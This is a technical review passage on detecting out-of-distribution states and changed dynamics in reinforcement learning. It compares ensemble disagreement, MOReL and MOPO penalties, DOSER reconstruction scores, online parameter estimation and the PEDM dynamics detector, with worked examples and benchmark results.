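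A k-nearest-neighbour detector avoids false alarms at the start of an episode if the data contain more than k starts, since each new start will have close neighbours. Ignoring alarms for the first few steps also works, but it would hide an unusual start, such as a crouch. A third option is to weight the training states by a discounted visitation distribution. With a discount of 0.99, the first ten steps have nearly 10% of the total weight, compared with 1% in a plain average over 1,000 steps.

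### Disagreement about value

A developer can use the uncertainty of a network trained on the data instead of storing the data itself. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) measure how uncertain the agent is about its Q-values. They rely on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the training data. Their detector therefore approximates a density score using the agent's predictions of reward.

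They tested three ways of estimating uncertainty. The first was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction, here 40 or 80 times. The second was a bootstrap ensemble of ten output layers, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers, with each head learning from either all of the data or a random 70%. The third added a fixed random function to each head to make the heads differ more at the start. In all three, the score is the variance of the predictions, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the mean training score by more than one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 16% of normal steps.

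The experiments isolate unfamiliar states well because they changed positions but not the rules of movement. In a 12-by-4 grid, the agent trained with starts in the five leftmost columns and goals in the five rightmost. Seven test configurations moved the starts right and the goals left, one column at a time, until they had swapped sides. In a second task, a simulated lunar lander trained with its landing pad in the upper left and then had to reach pads further and further towards the lower right. Sedlmeier and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of shifted steps that are detected).

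On the grid, the ensembles' F1 ranged from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for the fifth configuration, while dropout's ranged from 0.020 to 0.738. On the lander, the best ensemble reached an F1 of 0.903 for the largest shift, while dropout's stayed between 0.280 and 0.484. The ensembles' uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell, but dropout's uncertainty fell sharply between the second and third grid configurations even though the return was falling.

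The lowest ensemble score, an F1 of 0.674, is barely better than the 0.667 that a detector would get by raising an alarm at every step if half of the samples were shifted. But the smallest shift, which produced that score, is also an unfair test because it leaves four of the five start columns and four of the five goal columns in common with training. About 64% of the "shifted" episodes therefore begin with a combination that training could have produced. From the fifth configuration on, the columns no longer overlap, so the score there is a better guide to how well the ensembles detect shifts.

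### Disagreement about the next state

An ensemble can also predict the next state, which makes its disagreement independent of the reward. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, build an "unknown state-action detector" of this kind. Ideally, it would classify a state and action as known only if the learned model's predicted distribution of next states were guaranteed to be close to the true one. In practice, they train four models with different initial weights and different orderings of the data, and compute the largest disagreement between any two:

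disc(s,a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s,a) − f_j(s,a)‖.

The pair counts as unknown if the largest disagreement between the models exceeds a threshold the developer chooses. In the earlier example of three models predicting the walker's speed, the largest disagreement is 0.2 metres per second in mid-stride and 2.3 from the kneeling posture, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two cases. The maximum is more sensitive than the variance to a single model whose prediction differs from the others. This suits a cautious designer, but it also means that one badly trained model can cause familiar pairs to be marked as unknown.

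MOReL uses this detector while training the policy in the learned model, where imagined runs can reach states that the dataset lacks. When a run enters an unknown region, it moves to an artificial state called HALT and receives a penalty of −κ at every step from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted penalties total −100κ. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model cannot greatly exceed its value in the real environment. It can be far lower, however, if the policy enters unknown regions early. The bound on this gap includes a term proportional to the average of γ^T, where T is the time of the first entry. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.90 for an entry at step 10 and less than 0.01 for one at step 500.

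*MOPO* (2020) replaces the hard boundary with a graded penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 1 and the model predicts a reward of 2.0 for a familiar stride and an implausible 3.0 for a lunge from a kneeling posture. If the uncertainties are 0.1 and 2.3, the penalised rewards are 1.9 and 0.7, and the policy learns to prefer the stride. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two algorithms as otherwise similar, one cutting off unknown regions and the other subtracting a bonus.

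The choice of u affects what the penalty measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that u typically measures epistemic uncertainty, estimated by ensemble disagreement. But according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments tried only a "max aleatory" estimate, and later work added the alternatives. That estimate is the largest amount of noise that any ensemble member predicts. It can penalise loose gravel that the robot has crossed many times, and it need not rise in a new place where the members' predictions differ but each member predicts little noise. A MOPO model's usefulness as a detector of unfamiliar states therefore depends on which version of u it contains.

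Kidambi and colleagues compare the resulting policies on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for offline learning, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOReL averaged 64.4 over twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL beat MOPO on all eight datasets for the hopping and walking robots but lost on all four for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The algorithms differ in more than the penalty, so the results do not prove that a hard boundary is better. They fit the complaint in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset includes expert runs. On the datasets that mixed expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 23.7 for the hopping robot and 44.6 for the walking robot.

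The dataset's coverage of states and actions limits how well a policy trained with any penalty can perform. Kidambi and colleagues also trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size for each robot, one collected by a partly trained policy and one by taking random actions. The walker's average return was 3,709 with the partly trained policy's data and 1,290 with the random data.

A more basic weakness is that models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the walker's knee has a mechanical stop at 150 degrees, but no recorded stride bends it beyond 100. Four networks that have learned how the knee normally responds to torque may extend the same pattern and predict angles between 157 and 159 degrees. They disagree by at most 2 degrees, but all are wrong by at least 7 because the knee stops at 150. The state is unfamiliar even though the environment has not changed, and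 the only sign of this is the prediction error after the step. With the displaced cart in the earlier example, the ensemble disagreed but the prediction error stayed normal.

### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction detector trains a network to restore damaged copies of the training data, then flags new samples that the network restores poorly. DOSER, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise. One model covers the recorded states, and another covers the recorded actions given the state. To score a state s, the detector adds noise to produce s + σε, uses the state model to remove the noise in a single step, and measures the distance between the result and s. The model moves noisy samples towards the patterns it has learned, so a sample that does not follow those patterns ends up further from its original position. The threshold is a percentile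 of the scores on the training data.

In a numerical test, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the actions in 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores.

| Standard deviation of added noise | AUROC | Shifted samples caught | Normal samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58.2% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 96.6% | 0.9% |
| 5.0 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.9% |

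The first row is the most useful for choosing a detector. Despite an AUROC of 0.964, the detector misses 42% of the altered actions at a false-positive rate of almost 1%. The last row is an easy test, since torques in these locomotion tasks range from −1 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5 would put most of them far outside that range. More importantly, all three rows concern unfamiliar actions in familiar states, so they do not measure how well the state model would recognise a kneeling walker.

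Reconstruction error is also close to a density score. On an artificial dataset with a known density, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the error and the negative log-likelihood. On a HalfCheetah dataset, where they estimated the likelihood with another network, the correlation was 0.78. A detector based on reconstruction error therefore probably also tends to flag rare but harmless states, including the first steps of an episode if they make up too little of the data.

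Wang and colleagues also compared the diffusion model with other detectors in a task where an agent moves along a line towards zero. An ensemble of five dynamics models often classified unfamiliar samples as familiar. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble being unable to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. That explanation is doubtful here, because the noise in the dataset was in the actions, which a dynamics model receives as inputs. If the next position is simply the old position plus the step, the five models may have learned a rule that also works beyond the data. Their agreement would then correctly indicate that they can predict what happens next, even though it would not show whether the dataset contains the sample.

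### Why offline methods use penalties more than alarms

Offline methods mostly use these signals before deployment. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two common responses to distributional shift, both applied during training: keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy and estimating future reward conservatively. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) follows the same approach for real robots, penalising epistemic uncertainty while the policy trains in a learned model.

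One reason is that if an action leads somewhere uncertain during training, the policy can always learn a different one. An alarm during deployment needs a human, a backup controller or a method that steers the agent back towards familiar states. The standard benchmarks also favour handling uncertainty during training, because they rank algorithms by the return of the finished policy and don't count timely warnings.

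False positives also do much less harm in training than during execution. For several datasets that include expert runs, Wang and colleagues set DOSER's threshold at the 80th percentile, which classifies one in five recorded samples as OOD. A policy can still learn well with that setting. If the same threshold triggered an alarm on a robot that takes 125 steps a second, it would produce 25 false alarms a second even if the robot stayed within its data. A threshold at the 99th percentile would still produce more than one a second.

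MOReL's detector could nevertheless run during deployment, since it needs only the current state, the proposed action and four network evaluations. Its threshold would be hard to set beforehand, however, because the recorded data come from the behaviour policy and there are no normal runs of the learned policy. The learned policy may also legitimately visit some recorded states far more often than the behaviour policy did, so the detector's false-positive rate on normal runs could be very different.

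Training also steers the policy toward states where the ensemble's members predict high rewards and agree, including any where they all make the same mistake. An alarm based on the same ensemble would miss those shared mistakes. A second ensemble with a different architecture, ideally trained on data withheld from the first, would be a better monitor, though it could still share errors that come from gaps in the data.

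### Unfamiliar states that the policy handles well

A detector can correctly flag a state as unfamiliar and still raise a useless alarm, because neural networks often generalise beyond their training data. For example, a walker trained at speeds up to 4 metres a second may run well at 4.2. Kidambi and colleagues accept that their detector will flag some states where the model is accurate, because it tests whether accuracy can be guaranteed. They also treat generalisation as an advantage of their method, since the unknown region can be much smaller than the set of state-action pairs missing from the data.

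DOSER classifies unfamiliar actions as beneficial or harmful. It uses a learned model to predict the state that each action leads to. An action counts as beneficial if that state is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state the best recorded action would lead to. DOSER penalises the rest. In two HalfCheetah datasets with mostly mediocre behaviour, beneficial actions greatly outnumbered harmful ones during training. In a third, which included expert runs, the two were about equally common. These counts depend on DOSER's own model and value estimates, so they are weak evidence about the real environment.

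The finished policy's scores give independent but modest support for this distinction. Penalising every unfamiliar action equally lowered the score on one HalfCheetah dataset from 63.0 to 58.8, but made almost no difference on a walker dataset with expert runs (110.8 against 110.9). The distinction also requires a good dynamics model, because with a poorly trained one DOSER could perform worse than the version that penalised all unfamiliar actions.

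Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that safety-critical systems would benefit from detecting whether an agent has met a situation before or is generalising to a new one. Operators also need to know whether the generalisation works. A developer with a simulator can test this by starting the trained policy from the states that the detector flags and recording how often it recovers. If the walker recovers from nearly all states flagged at a given score, a threshold at that score is too low for an alarm that stops the robot. A developer who has only the fixed dataset cannot run this check and has to choose between accepting the extra alarms and collecting more data.

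## Detecting changed parameters such as friction and gravity

A change in friction or gravity can alter the effect of nearly every action, but a single number describes it. That number usually stays the same for a whole run, so each step adds evidence about its value. It also has a physical meaning, so an engineer can compare an estimate with the values used in training. An alarm that reports friction of about 0.2, when training never went below 0.4, is more useful than one that reports only that something looks unusual.

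### Where parameters belong in the decision process

Prashant and colleagues cite *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* as a source for defining OOD execution as a change in parameters, but the framework Haider and colleagues set out there in 2021 is broader. It sorts disturbances by which part of the Markov decision process (S, A, R, P, μ₀) they alter, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the transition function and the distribution of starting states. Their example is an automated vehicle that must cross a warehouse without collisions. They list seven hazards absent from training, including workers in the way, a changed layout, several goals, a malfunction and noisy sensors, and trace each to one or two of the five components.

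Haider and colleagues argue that isolating an issue in this way makes it easier to detect and handle, but they treat detection as a separate problem. Their scheme puts novel states that the agent is expected to handle in a "robustness region" and samples from a different distribution in a separate region, so a new state isn't necessarily OOD.

The framework groups lower friction and swapped motor cables together as changes to P, but a detector needs to distinguish them because only friction has a value to estimate. Writing the transition function as P_θ(s'|s,a), where θ is a list of parameters, helps make this distinction. A parameter change alters θ but not the form of the function, while swapped cables produce a function that may not match any value of θ.

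### The training range sets the boundary

Developers often train a policy with domain randomisation, which draws new values of θ at random for each episode. This changes which values count as unfamiliar. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) defines a deployment environment as in-distribution if its parameters lie in the set that training covered, and as OOD otherwise.

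The same floor can therefore be normal for one robot and OOD for another. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated one-legged hopper, *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) and *ODYSSEY* (2025) each trained a four-legged robot, and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trained a humanoid. Their friction values are only roughly comparable because simulators have different rules for combining the friction of two touching surfaces.

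| Robot | Friction in training | Is 0.35 in range? | Is 1.8 in range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (Yu and colleagues) | 0.3 to 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Four-legged robot (Kumar, Fu and colleagues) | 0.05 to 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Four-legged robot (*ODYSSEY*) | 0.4 to 2.0 | No | Yes |
| Humanoid, static friction (*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*) | 0.3 to 1.6 | Yes | No |

The parameter range in a configuration file may differ from the range used in training. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand that manipulates a cube. The training code drew a random friction and mass for the cube but overwrote both before updating the simulator, so the policies trained with a fixed friction of 0.3 and a fixed mass of 69.2 grams. A detector that took its range from the random draws would have accepted cubes with friction and mass values that the policy had never trained on. Developers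 should log the values that the simulator actually uses.

*DADP* (2026) tests policies on parameter combinations from the training data, new combinations within the training ranges, and combinations outside those ranges. When several parameters vary, a new combination can lie within every range and still be far from anything in training. For example, if ten parameters vary independently and uniformly, all ten fall in the top fifth of their ranges about once in ten million draws. A detector should therefore compare an estimate with the combinations that training sampled, not just with each range separately. The formal definition by Danesh and colleagues can't identify which individual values training covered, because it measures coverage by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives one number for two whole distributions.

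A policy can also succeed outside the ranges it was trained on. Kumar, Fu and colleagues tested their robot in simulation on slightly wider parameter ranges than in training, such as payloads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6. If each of the six parameters they list were drawn once, uniformly, from its test range, only about 10% of test settings would lie within all six training ranges. The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial, although its training included no sinking ground or vegetation. It also succeeded in 70% of trials on steps down a hiking trail, although it hadn't trained on stairs.

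### Estimating the parameter

The cart from the earlier example, s' = 0.9s + a + noise, shows how much estimating a parameter directly can help. Suppose a weak spring pulls the cart towards its mark and thick grease on the track slows it down, so that without a push it keeps 90% of its distance from the mark at each step. Someone then replaces the grease with a thinner one, and the cart keeps only 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the pushes and noise have the same effect as before.

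With the policy's push of −0.4s, the combined rule changes from s' = 0.5s + noise to s' = 0.2s + noise, and the standard deviation of the position falls from 0.115 to 0.102. The old model still predicts 0.5s, so its error is now −0.3s plus noise. The standard deviation of that error is √(0.09 × 0.0104 + 0.01) = 0.105, up from 0.100. An alarm set at an error of 0.3 would go off on 0.41% of steps instead of 0.27%, so no one could recognise the change from a single step.

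A regression can recognise it over many steps. The detector subtracts the known push from each new position and fits a line through the origin to the results. The slope,

θ̂ = Σ s(s' − a) / Σ s²,

is an estimate of the coefficient. After n steps, its standard error is about 0.1/(0.102√n). At 96 steps this is 0.10, so the drop of 0.3 from 0.9 to 0.6 is three standard errors. At the walker's 125 steps a second, that would take less than a second.

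A difference of three standard errors is still too small for a reliable alarm. A detector that raises an alarm when the slope over 96 steps is below 0.75 catches 93% of the changed windows but flags 4.5% of the normal ones. With 400 steps and the same threshold, it catches about 99.9% of the changed windows and flags about 0.03% of the normal ones.

A detector that averages squared prediction errors would need about 2,050 steps to reach three standard errors, over twenty times as many as the regression. The squared errors grow by only 9% on average, and squaring discards the sign of each error. The regression uses the signed errors, which now tend to be negative to the right of the mark and positive to the left.

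When training randomises the coefficient, a detector must test whether the coefficient has left the training range, not just whether it has changed. If training covered 0.5 to 1.0, the new value of 0.6 is in range, and the detector should not raise an alarm however much data it collects. If training covered 0.7 to 1.0, the new value is only 0.1 outside the range, and showing this at three standard errors takes 864 steps. The number of steps grows with the inverse square of the gap, so values just outside the range take very long to detect. These values are usually the least urgent, because a policy rarely fails abruptly at the edge of its training range.

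### Parameters that a run does not reveal

Similar reasoning works for more complex systems. If a simulator predicts the next state as f_θ(s,a), a developer can look for the θ whose predictions best match the run. For one parameter and one measured quantity with noise σ, the standard error is approximately

σ / √(Σ (∂f/∂θ)²).

A step counts more when the next state depends more strongly on the parameter. For the cart, this dependence is s, which is zero at the mark, so a step that starts there gives no information about the coefficient.

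Changes in friction are hard to detect while a robot's feet don't slip. A foot slips only when the horizontal force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the vertical force. If a walking robot's gait never needs a ratio of horizontal to vertical force above 0.4, then with rigid contacts it moves the same way on a floor with a coefficient of 0.5 as on one with 1.0. Its motion shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.4. A drop from 1.0 to 0.5 is harmless until the robot turns sharply or brakes. To detect it earlier, an operator has to make the robot test the floor, for instance by pushing one foot sideways while the others hold its weight. Changes in gravity are easier to detect because gravity acts on the robot at every step.

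Changes to different parameters can also have the same effect. In the equations of a simple pendulum driven by a motor, mass appears only in the ratio of torque to mass, so doubling the pendulum's mass has exactly the same effect as halving the motor's torque. The policy can also make changes hard to distinguish. The cart's push is always −0.4s, so the data determine only the combined coefficient. A value of 0.2 fits either thinner grease or the old grease with pushes 1.75 times as strong, since 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.2. The detector can detect the change but can't identify its cause unless the policy sometimes varies its push at random.

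### Policies that estimate parameters as they run

Robotics researchers developed online parameter estimation to help policies adapt, not to raise alarms. Yu and colleagues trained two networks in simulation. An estimator predicts the parameters from the last three steps of motion, and a "universal policy" takes the state and the parameters as input. In one test, their hopper crossed a track with a friction of 0.9 everywhere except between 20 and 30 metres. When the friction there was 0.55, the estimate followed the change, although the estimator had never trained on a run in which friction varied. A policy that kept assuming 0.9 performed worse.

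The estimator can also face inputs outside its training distribution. Yu and colleagues first trained it on runs in which the policy was given the correct parameters, and the combined system performed badly. The estimator's errors compounded, as in imitation learning, because acting on a wrong estimate produced motions absent from its training data. They fixed this by adding runs in which the policy acted on the estimator's outputs. A detector built on such an estimator is likely to be least reliable when the robot is stumbling.

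Detection faces a more serious problem outside the training range. Yu and colleagues trained a cart to swing up a pole 0.2 to 0.8 metres long, then tested it with heavier weights and poles of up to 1.4 metres. The policy did much better with the estimator's values than with the true ones. They tentatively suggest that the estimator learned to vary its output over time, in effect switching between behaviours the policy already had. This helps control but makes the estimate less useful for detection. The estimator's training targets all lay between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, so it may well give a familiar length for an unfamiliar pole. A detector that waits for the estimate to leave that range could then miss the changes it is meant to detect. The regression on the cart avoids this problem because it calculates the coefficient from the run itself instead of relying on values learned in training.

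Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method by Kumar, Fu and colleagues, describes the environment with eight numbers that have no set physical meaning. During training, one network compresses 17 environment values, including friction and payload, into these eight numbers, which the policy receives as input. A second network learns to estimate them from the last 50 steps, or half a second, of states and actions. On the real robot, it updates the estimates ten times a second while the policy acts a hundred times a second. Compression helps when different parameters have identical effects. Kumar, Fu and colleagues stress that the eight numbers need not be correct as long as they lead to the right action, so an operator can't read friction from them. A monitor could measure how far the numbers are from their training values, but the compression may map a new floor and a familiar one to the same eight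 numbers.

In RMA, parameters can also change during a run. Training redraws them with a probability of 0.004, which would mean every 2.5 seconds on average if this applies at each of the hundred steps per second. For that policy, a floor that suddenly becomes slippery mid-run is still in-distribution if both friction values are within the training range.

Recent work continues to use the estimates mainly for adaptation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies a single policy to 100 unseen racing vehicles. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) returns to explicit estimates, here of a four-legged robot's body. Policies that received explicit or compressed estimates performed nearly as well as one that knew the true body, and generally did better on altered bodies than a policy that mapped past motion straight to actions. These results suggest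 that using explicit, readable estimates need not reduce performance much, which favours them where an operator also wants an alarm.

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) comes closer to detection. Its method keeps a library of learned contexts for different kinds of dynamics, and the paper proposes diagnosing OOD conditions when no context predicts the observed transitions or when the model's predictive uncertainty stays high. The diagnosis could trigger a safe mode or a request for human help, but the paper leaves this to future work. The same test would improve any parameter estimator. The detector would find the best-fitting parameter values within the training range and check whether the remaining errors are larger than they were in training. If they are, either a parameter is outside its training range or the list of parameters is incomplete.

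Lists of physical parameters are probably often incomplete. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) argues against RMA and related methods that real changes involve unmodelled, interacting and time-varying factors that no fixed set of physical parameters fully describes. For example, if a loose joint catches once per stride, an estimator that estimates only friction and mass may attribute the effect to slightly higher friction, and only the leftover errors would show that this is wrong.

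### When uncertainty estimates detect a parameter change

According to Prashant and colleagues, uncertainty estimates detect parameter changes but not changes in transition dynamics. However, a change in friction is normally a change of both kinds. Detection depends on whether the change takes the agent to unfamiliar states.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides early evidence that uncertainty can be used to detect changed parameters. For CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the strength of the push from a tenth to ten times their normal values. For a pendulum, they varied gravity, mass, length, maximum speed and maximum torque by factors of up to 20, but they did not vary friction in either task.

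They compared an ensemble against dropout and DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual connections instead of whole units. Each row below gives AUROCs from five trials on one changed environment.

| Change | Detector | Best trial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length 0.5 to 2 | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, pole length 0.5 to 2 | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
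| CartPole, gravity 9.8 to 78.4 | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole, push strength 10 to 2.5 | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, gravity 10 to 50 | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, length 1 to 5 | DropConnect | 0.726 | 0.636 |
| Pendulum, length 1 to 0.1 | Ensemble | 0.619 | 0.602 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles work best overall, but the means support this only weakly. The ensemble and DropConnect perform almost equally on the longer CartPole pole, and the ensemble comes last on the pendulum. The smallest change in either task halves or doubles a parameter. The researchers tested the detectors only on versions in which the trained agent failed. A failing agent usually ends up in unusual states, such as a pole far from upright, so this selection favours detectors that respond to unfamiliar states. The results therefore provide little evidence about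 small changes or changes that the agent copes with.

For the longer pole, the ensemble's uncertainty was above the threshold from the early steps of the episode. The ensemble's input contains only the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, so it could not have detected the length directly. CartPole draws its starting state the same way for every pole length, so the input contains no information about the length until the pole begins to move differently.

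Stan (2025), in *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, tested smaller changes. His agent predicts a range of possible returns for each action, and the detector measures the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, averaged over the second half of each episode and then over 100 episodes. The gap was 0.185 at the training length of 0.5 and practically the same at 0.45 and 0.55. It rose to 2.18 at 1.0 and 2.64 at 2.0, then fell to 1.03 at 20. The detector therefore missed changes of 10% and caught a doubling, but the gap can't be used to estimate the length, because a gap of about 2.2 could mean a length of 1.0 or 3.0.

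Danesh and colleagues train their ensemble of Q-value estimators to disagree when parameters change. The members learn accurate values on data from the normal simulator and receive a penalty for matching their usual training targets on data from a version with one parameter randomised. The developer then measures their disagreement on a small dataset from the intended environment. Until the disagreement falls below a threshold, the developer widens the randomisation, retrains the policy and measures again. This check takes place before deployment and avoids having to train the policy on the real robot.

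However, each ensemble member still receives only a state and an action, and the cart visits much the same positions and makes much the same pushes with thick grease as with thin. To detect the change, the members would have to agree on those inputs in the normal data and disagree on the same inputs in the randomised data, which is impossible. Danesh and colleagues support their approach with a proposition that any parameter change outside the training range shifts the true Q-values by at least a proportional amount. This can't be right as stated, because their own list of possible parameters includes colour, and repainting the floor doesn't affect the Q-values of a robot that has no camera. The bound relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change but don't force it to change at all. Even a real shift in the true values would not guarantee disagreement, because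 the ensemble learned its values from the training data.

The cart shows both outcomes. Disagreement within its ensemble of dynamics models is proportional to the distance from the mark, so it rises by 44% if the coefficient goes up to 1.2 but falls by 12% if the coefficient drops to 0.6. After the drop, the cart looks more normal than it did before the change, however long the detector runs. A similar effect may explain why, in Prashant and colleagues' tests, a value-uncertainty detector did worse than guessing on parameter changes to a simulated four-legged robot, with an AUROC of 0.376.

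### Whether a harmless change deserves an alarm

Thinner grease improves the cart's performance. If the reward penalises the squared distance from the mark, the average penalty falls by 22%, and the policy also uses smaller pushes. An equally large rise in the coefficient, to 1.2, would more than double the penalty. An alarm based only on the distance between the estimate and 0.9 would respond to both changes in the same way.

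Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the assumption behind such an alarm, "everything new is dangerous", as quite limiting. In its example, an agent that has learned to stack cubes can handle a larger cube but not a sphere, although both are new. Stan's detector has the same limitation. It flagged a pole length of 0.1, although the agent still balanced that pole for the full 500 steps.

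With an explicit estimate, a developer can separate the two questions. Before deployment, the developer tests the trained policy in the simulator over a grid of parameter values, including some outside the training range, and records the return at each. During deployment, the detector checks the plausible values of the parameter against these results. If the policy fails at any of them, the detector stops the robot or calls an operator. Otherwise, it records the change in a maintenance log. For the cart, a fall to 0.6 would go in the log, where a technician might notice that the grease is wearing thin.

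The simulator results apply only if the simulator's parameters can describe the real change. If the best-fitting parameters still leave unusually large errors, a good simulated return at those values does not justify withholding the alarm.

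## Detecting a change in what actions do, one step at a time

A detector can learn how a robot normally responds to its commands and compare each new response with that. The comparison needs only the state before a step, the action and the state after it. It requires no assumptions about the cause, so it can catch changes that have no parameter to estimate, such as swapped motor cables or a fault that nobody thought to list.

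### Learning the normal response

Learned models of a robot's dynamics can be accurate a step or so ahead but are much less accurate over long horizons, where each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Haider and colleagues point out that a detector can avoid this problem by predicting one step at a time, always from the observed state. Their detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), has become a common baseline for later detectors.

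To build it, the developer freezes the trained policy, runs it in the training environment for 50 episodes and records every transition (s, a, s'). The developer then fits the model on nine tenths of the data and uses the rest to set the alarm threshold. If episodes last 150 steps, the model learns from only 6,750 transitions.

PEDM is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each takes the state and the commanded action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state. Each network's resample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. For each number in the next state, the training loss is

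log(σ²)/2 + (s' − μ)²/(2σ²),

plus a constant. This is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network gave to the observed outcome. Suppose a prediction is off by 0.1. If the network's σ was also 0.1, the loss is −1.8. If σ was 1, the loss is about 0, and if σ was 0.01, it is 45. Overconfidence therefore costs far more than caution, and the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error. In this way the network learns how noisy each outcome is, although nobody has labelled the noise.

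During deployment, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network's predicted distribution, 1,000 in all. After the robot moves, it computes the squared difference between each draw and the observed state, averaged over the numbers in the state. The smallest of the 1,000 results is the anomaly score. Mittag and colleagues measured a median time of 0.22 milliseconds per step for PEDM, well within the walker's 8 milliseconds per step.

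### Why the score is the smallest error

Haider and colleagues reason that one correct prediction is enough to call a step normal. Suppose the walker is in a posture that has little training data, and the five networks predict forward speeds of 0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.7 metres per second. The actual speed is 1.0, as it would have been in training. Ignoring the random draws, the average squared error is 0.29 and the smallest is zero.

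Later, in mid-stride, a motor weakens. The networks predict speeds of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, but the actual speed is 0.6. The average squared error is now 0.16 and the smallest is 0.14. Using the average would rank the earlier harmless step as more abnormal than the fault, while using the minimum ranks the fault as more abnormal. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the maximum, median and mean, and found that the minimum worked best in all their scenarios.

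Taking the minimum also makes the detector miss some faults. If the motor had weakened in the rare posture, a speed of 0.6 would have been within 0.1 of one of the predictions, and the detector would probably have missed the change. In theory, enough draws will always include one close to the observed state, even if the dynamics have changed. When the state is a single number, as with the cart in the earlier examples, 1,000 draws are already too many, because an outcome two standard deviations from the predicted mean typically has a draw within about a hundredth of a standard deviation of it. Haider and colleagues did not have this problem in their tasks, where the state has between 5 and 23 numbers and a draw has to be close in all of them at once. For a system with one or two state variables, a developer would do better to measure the error from each network's mean.

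### Severe and minor changes

The tests used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: CartPole, HalfCheetah, Pusher (a robot arm pushes an object) and Reacher (a robot arm reaches for a target). Haider and colleagues made five kinds of change, one at a time. They scaled the mass of every body part, multiplied the policy's actions by a constant, added a constant to the actions, added random noise to the actions, or applied a constant outside force to one part of the robot. For each kind, they ran 100 episodes in which the change began at a random step and lasted until the episode ended.

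Severe changes altered the original values by up to 100%. The researchers picked sizes that visibly affected the policy without making it fail entirely. The table gives the AUROC for PEDM, for two other scores calculated from the same five networks, and for two nearest-neighbour detectors.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest prediction error (PEDM) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
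| Likelihood of the observed state, same networks | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Spread of the draws, same networks | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours, state only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, state, action and next state | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A nearest-neighbour search does as well as PEDM on HalfCheetah and nearly as well on Pusher. The changes in these two tasks put the robot in unusual states, so a detector of unfamiliar states catches them too. The methods perform differently on CartPole, where the policy corrects for the disturbance so well that the cart and pole stay in familiar positions and only the effect of each push is different.

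Adding the action and the next state to the nearest-neighbour search raises its AUROC on CartPole from 0.49 to 0.65 but changes little elsewhere. Haider and colleagues say that including the action makes the search more like a real dynamics model. The comparison alone can't show that the action is responsible, because the richer version also includes the next state, which would reveal some changed responses by itself.

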